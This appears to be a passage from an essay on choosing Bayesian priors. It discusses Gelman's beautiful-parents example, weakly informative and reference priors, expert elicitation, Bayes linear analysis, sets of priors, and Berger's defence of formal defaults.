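Large samples do not guarantee that a default prior is harmless even in simple models. Gelman and colleagues discuss a 2007 paper which claimed that beautiful parents have more daughters. In a survey with about 3,000 respondents, the share of girls was 8 percentage points higher among the children of the most attractive parents, with a standard error of 3.3 points. Demographers know, however, that this share is very stable. In the United States it differs by only about half a point between white and black parents. Gelman and colleagues compare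 three priors for the difference in the whole population, from which the probabilities in the last column follow:

| Prior for the difference | Posterior mean | Probability that beautiful parents have more girls |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | 8 points | 99.2% |
| Normal, mean 0, standard deviation 0.5 points | 0.2 points | 64% |
| Normal, mean 0, standard deviation 0.1 points | 0.007 points | 53% |

The flat prior causes trouble here because it treats large differences as plausible. If the share of girls in each group has its own flat prior, the probability that the two shares differ by less than one percentage point is only 2%. Changing the scale would not help, because both shares are close to one half, where a prior that is flat on the log-odds scale gives practically the same result as one that is flat on the difference. Independent Beta(1/2, 1/2) priors would not help either, because each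 adds only half a girl and half a boy to the counts.

Gelman and colleagues call the prior in the middle row weakly informative. Such priors use general knowledge about a type of problem to keep estimates reasonable, without including everything an expert knows. To check one, the analyst simulates data from the prior and judges whether they look plausible. Beta(1/2, 1/2) would fail this check for an ordinary coin, because ten tosses would all land the same way in 35% of simulations. An improper prior cannot be checked this way because it cannot generate data, as *Don't say "improper prior." Say "non-generative model"* points out.

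They also argue that the usual large-sample justifications for reference and matching priors assume a strong signal, but researchers with more data tend to ask about smaller effects. In some spatial models, the data never determine certain parameters separately, however densely one samples a fixed region, so the prior for those parameters continues to matter.

The weakness of this approach is that the answer depends on a number someone has to choose. Birth records support a standard deviation of 0.5 points in this example, but a laboratory studying a new effect may have no comparable data. Formal rules can also use prior knowledge. Bernardo described to Irony and Singpurwalla how to maximise the missing information subject to constraints. If a parameter only shifts the data and the analyst specifies its prior mean and variance, the result is a normal prior with those values. If the standard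 error is treated as known, this method reproduces the middle row of the table, but the analyst still has to supply the standard deviation of 0.5 points.

### Asking the experts

Lindley would base the whole prior on what people know. In his comment on the dialogue, he argues that data never speak for themselves. John learns very little from a map with directions to his own house, but Jean learns a lot from it if she wants to visit him. Lindley also says that no one has ever held an opinion corresponding to an improper prior.

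In practice, a full prior contains far more detail than anyone can supply. Berger describes a study of car fuel economy with about 3,000 parameters, for which he and his colleagues questioned statistically trained engineers at great expense. The engineers' priors were initially much too narrow, and different engineers' priors almost never overlapped. Some engineers were confused about what a positive correlation means. In the end, the study used objective priors for the vast majority of parameters and expert priors mainly for those with no data.

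Michael Goldstein's Bayes linear analysis asks for less. Experts specify only the means, variances and covariances of the quantities of interest, and the method adjusts the means in proportion to how far the data depart from expectation. For a coin, the analyst might expect p to be 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.1. After three heads in ten tosses, the adjusted estimate is

0.5 + 0.01/(0.01 + 0.024) × (0.3 − 0.5) = 0.44

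where 0.01 is the prior variance of p and 0.024 is the expected variance of the proportion of heads for a given p. The analyst does not have to decide how much probability lies near 0 or 1. The price is that the result is an adjusted mean and variance, from which the probability that p exceeds 0.5, for example, does not follow.

### Sets of priors

If no single distribution can express ignorance, an analyst could use many at once. In 1991 Peter Walley developed the theory behind this approach, which replaces exact probabilities with intervals and updates every prior compatible with them. Cox's comment on the dialogue offers some support, because he denied that all probabilities are comparable and thought the usual argument for a single prior fails if there are different kinds of uncertainty. Bernardo saw no need for different kinds of uncertainty. He compared exact probabilities to the real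 numbers physicists use for measurements, although no instrument is infinitely precise, and he recommended taking them with "a large pinch of salt" and plenty of sensitivity analysis.

For the coin, one simple set of priors contains every Beta(a, b) with a + b = 1. Before any tosses, these priors give probabilities of heads on the next toss anywhere between 0 and 1, which describes ignorance much better than the single value of 0.5 from Beta(1/2, 1/2). After three heads in twelve tosses, the probabilities range from 0.231 to 0.308. Jeffreys' rule gave 0.269 or 0.240, depending on the stopping rule, and both values are within this range.

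Even this set is informative about some questions, because every prior in it puts at least 12.8% of its mass within 0.01 of 0 or 1. Adding every possible prior would remove that commitment, but then the analyst could never learn anything, because the set would include priors that put all their mass on a single value of p, and no number of tosses can change those. A set of priors can therefore express ignorance about some questions, but the analyst still has to choose a set that allows learning.

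Berger found the foundational arguments for this approach compelling. But in 2004 he judged that the sets of priors that are easy to work with tend to give intervals too wide to be useful, and that removing unreasonable priors to narrow the intervals makes the computation hard.

### Formal and casual defaults

Berger defends objective priors by comparing them with what analysts use when they have no time for elicitation. Many praise subjective priors but use a constant, a very wide normal curve, a prior just broad enough to cover the likelihood, or one they adjust until the answer "looks nice". Berger accepts that such methods can work very well in practice. But he objects that nobody has established how well they perform in general, whereas statisticians have studied formal priors model by model and checked their posteriors and coverage.

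Casually chosen priors can also hide assumptions. Some analysts convert an unbounded parameter to a scale from 0 to 1 and put a flat prior on that scale, which guarantees a proper prior. For a positive quantity θ, the conversion θ/(1 + θ) gives the prior 1/(1 + θ)², which puts half its probability below 1 whether θ is measured in metres or miles. Berger objects that this amounts to choosing a subjective prior without admitting it. A prior centred on the likelihood is also flawed because it uses the data twice.

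Berger's example of a good formal default comes from medicine. Douglas Mossman, a psychiatrist, wanted an interval for the probability that a patient with a positive test has the disease. That probability depends on three unknown proportions: the share of people with the disease, and the chances of a positive test with and without it. Berger suggested giving each proportion a Beta(1/2, 1/2) prior and using the resulting posteriors. Within hours, Mossman had programmed a spreadsheet to draw the three proportions from their posteriors 10,000 times, compute the probability of disease each time, and cut off the lowest and highest 2.5% of the results to get the interval.

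In simulations with 20 observations for each proportion, Berger's interval missed the true value 2.2% to 2.9% of the time on each side, close to the intended 2.5%. In one case, a standard method based on log-odds missed 0.04% of the time on one side and 4.4% on the other. Gart–Nam, a more elaborate classical method, came nearly as close as Berger's. The comparison shows that a formal prior can work well, but it did not include flat priors, so it does not show that a casual Bayesian default would have done worse.

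*The Bayesian Way* (2025) recommends using prior information where it exists, and well-motivated defaults in high-dimensional or data-limited problems, where eliciting a prior is impractical. This advice is reasonable for three well-defined proportions. But the decay models were high-dimensional and the survey contained little information about the effect, and in both cases standard defaults gave very misleading answers. In such problems, statisticians cannot assume that formal priors will work as well as they have in standard models.

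Berger also recommends running both an objective and a subjective analysis and, if the two disagree substantially, checking whether the difference comes from features of the subjective prior that the analyst trusts. In the survey of parents, the probability of an effect falls from 99.2% under the flat prior to 53% under the most informative one. The difference comes from decades of birth records, which most analysts would trust more than a single survey.
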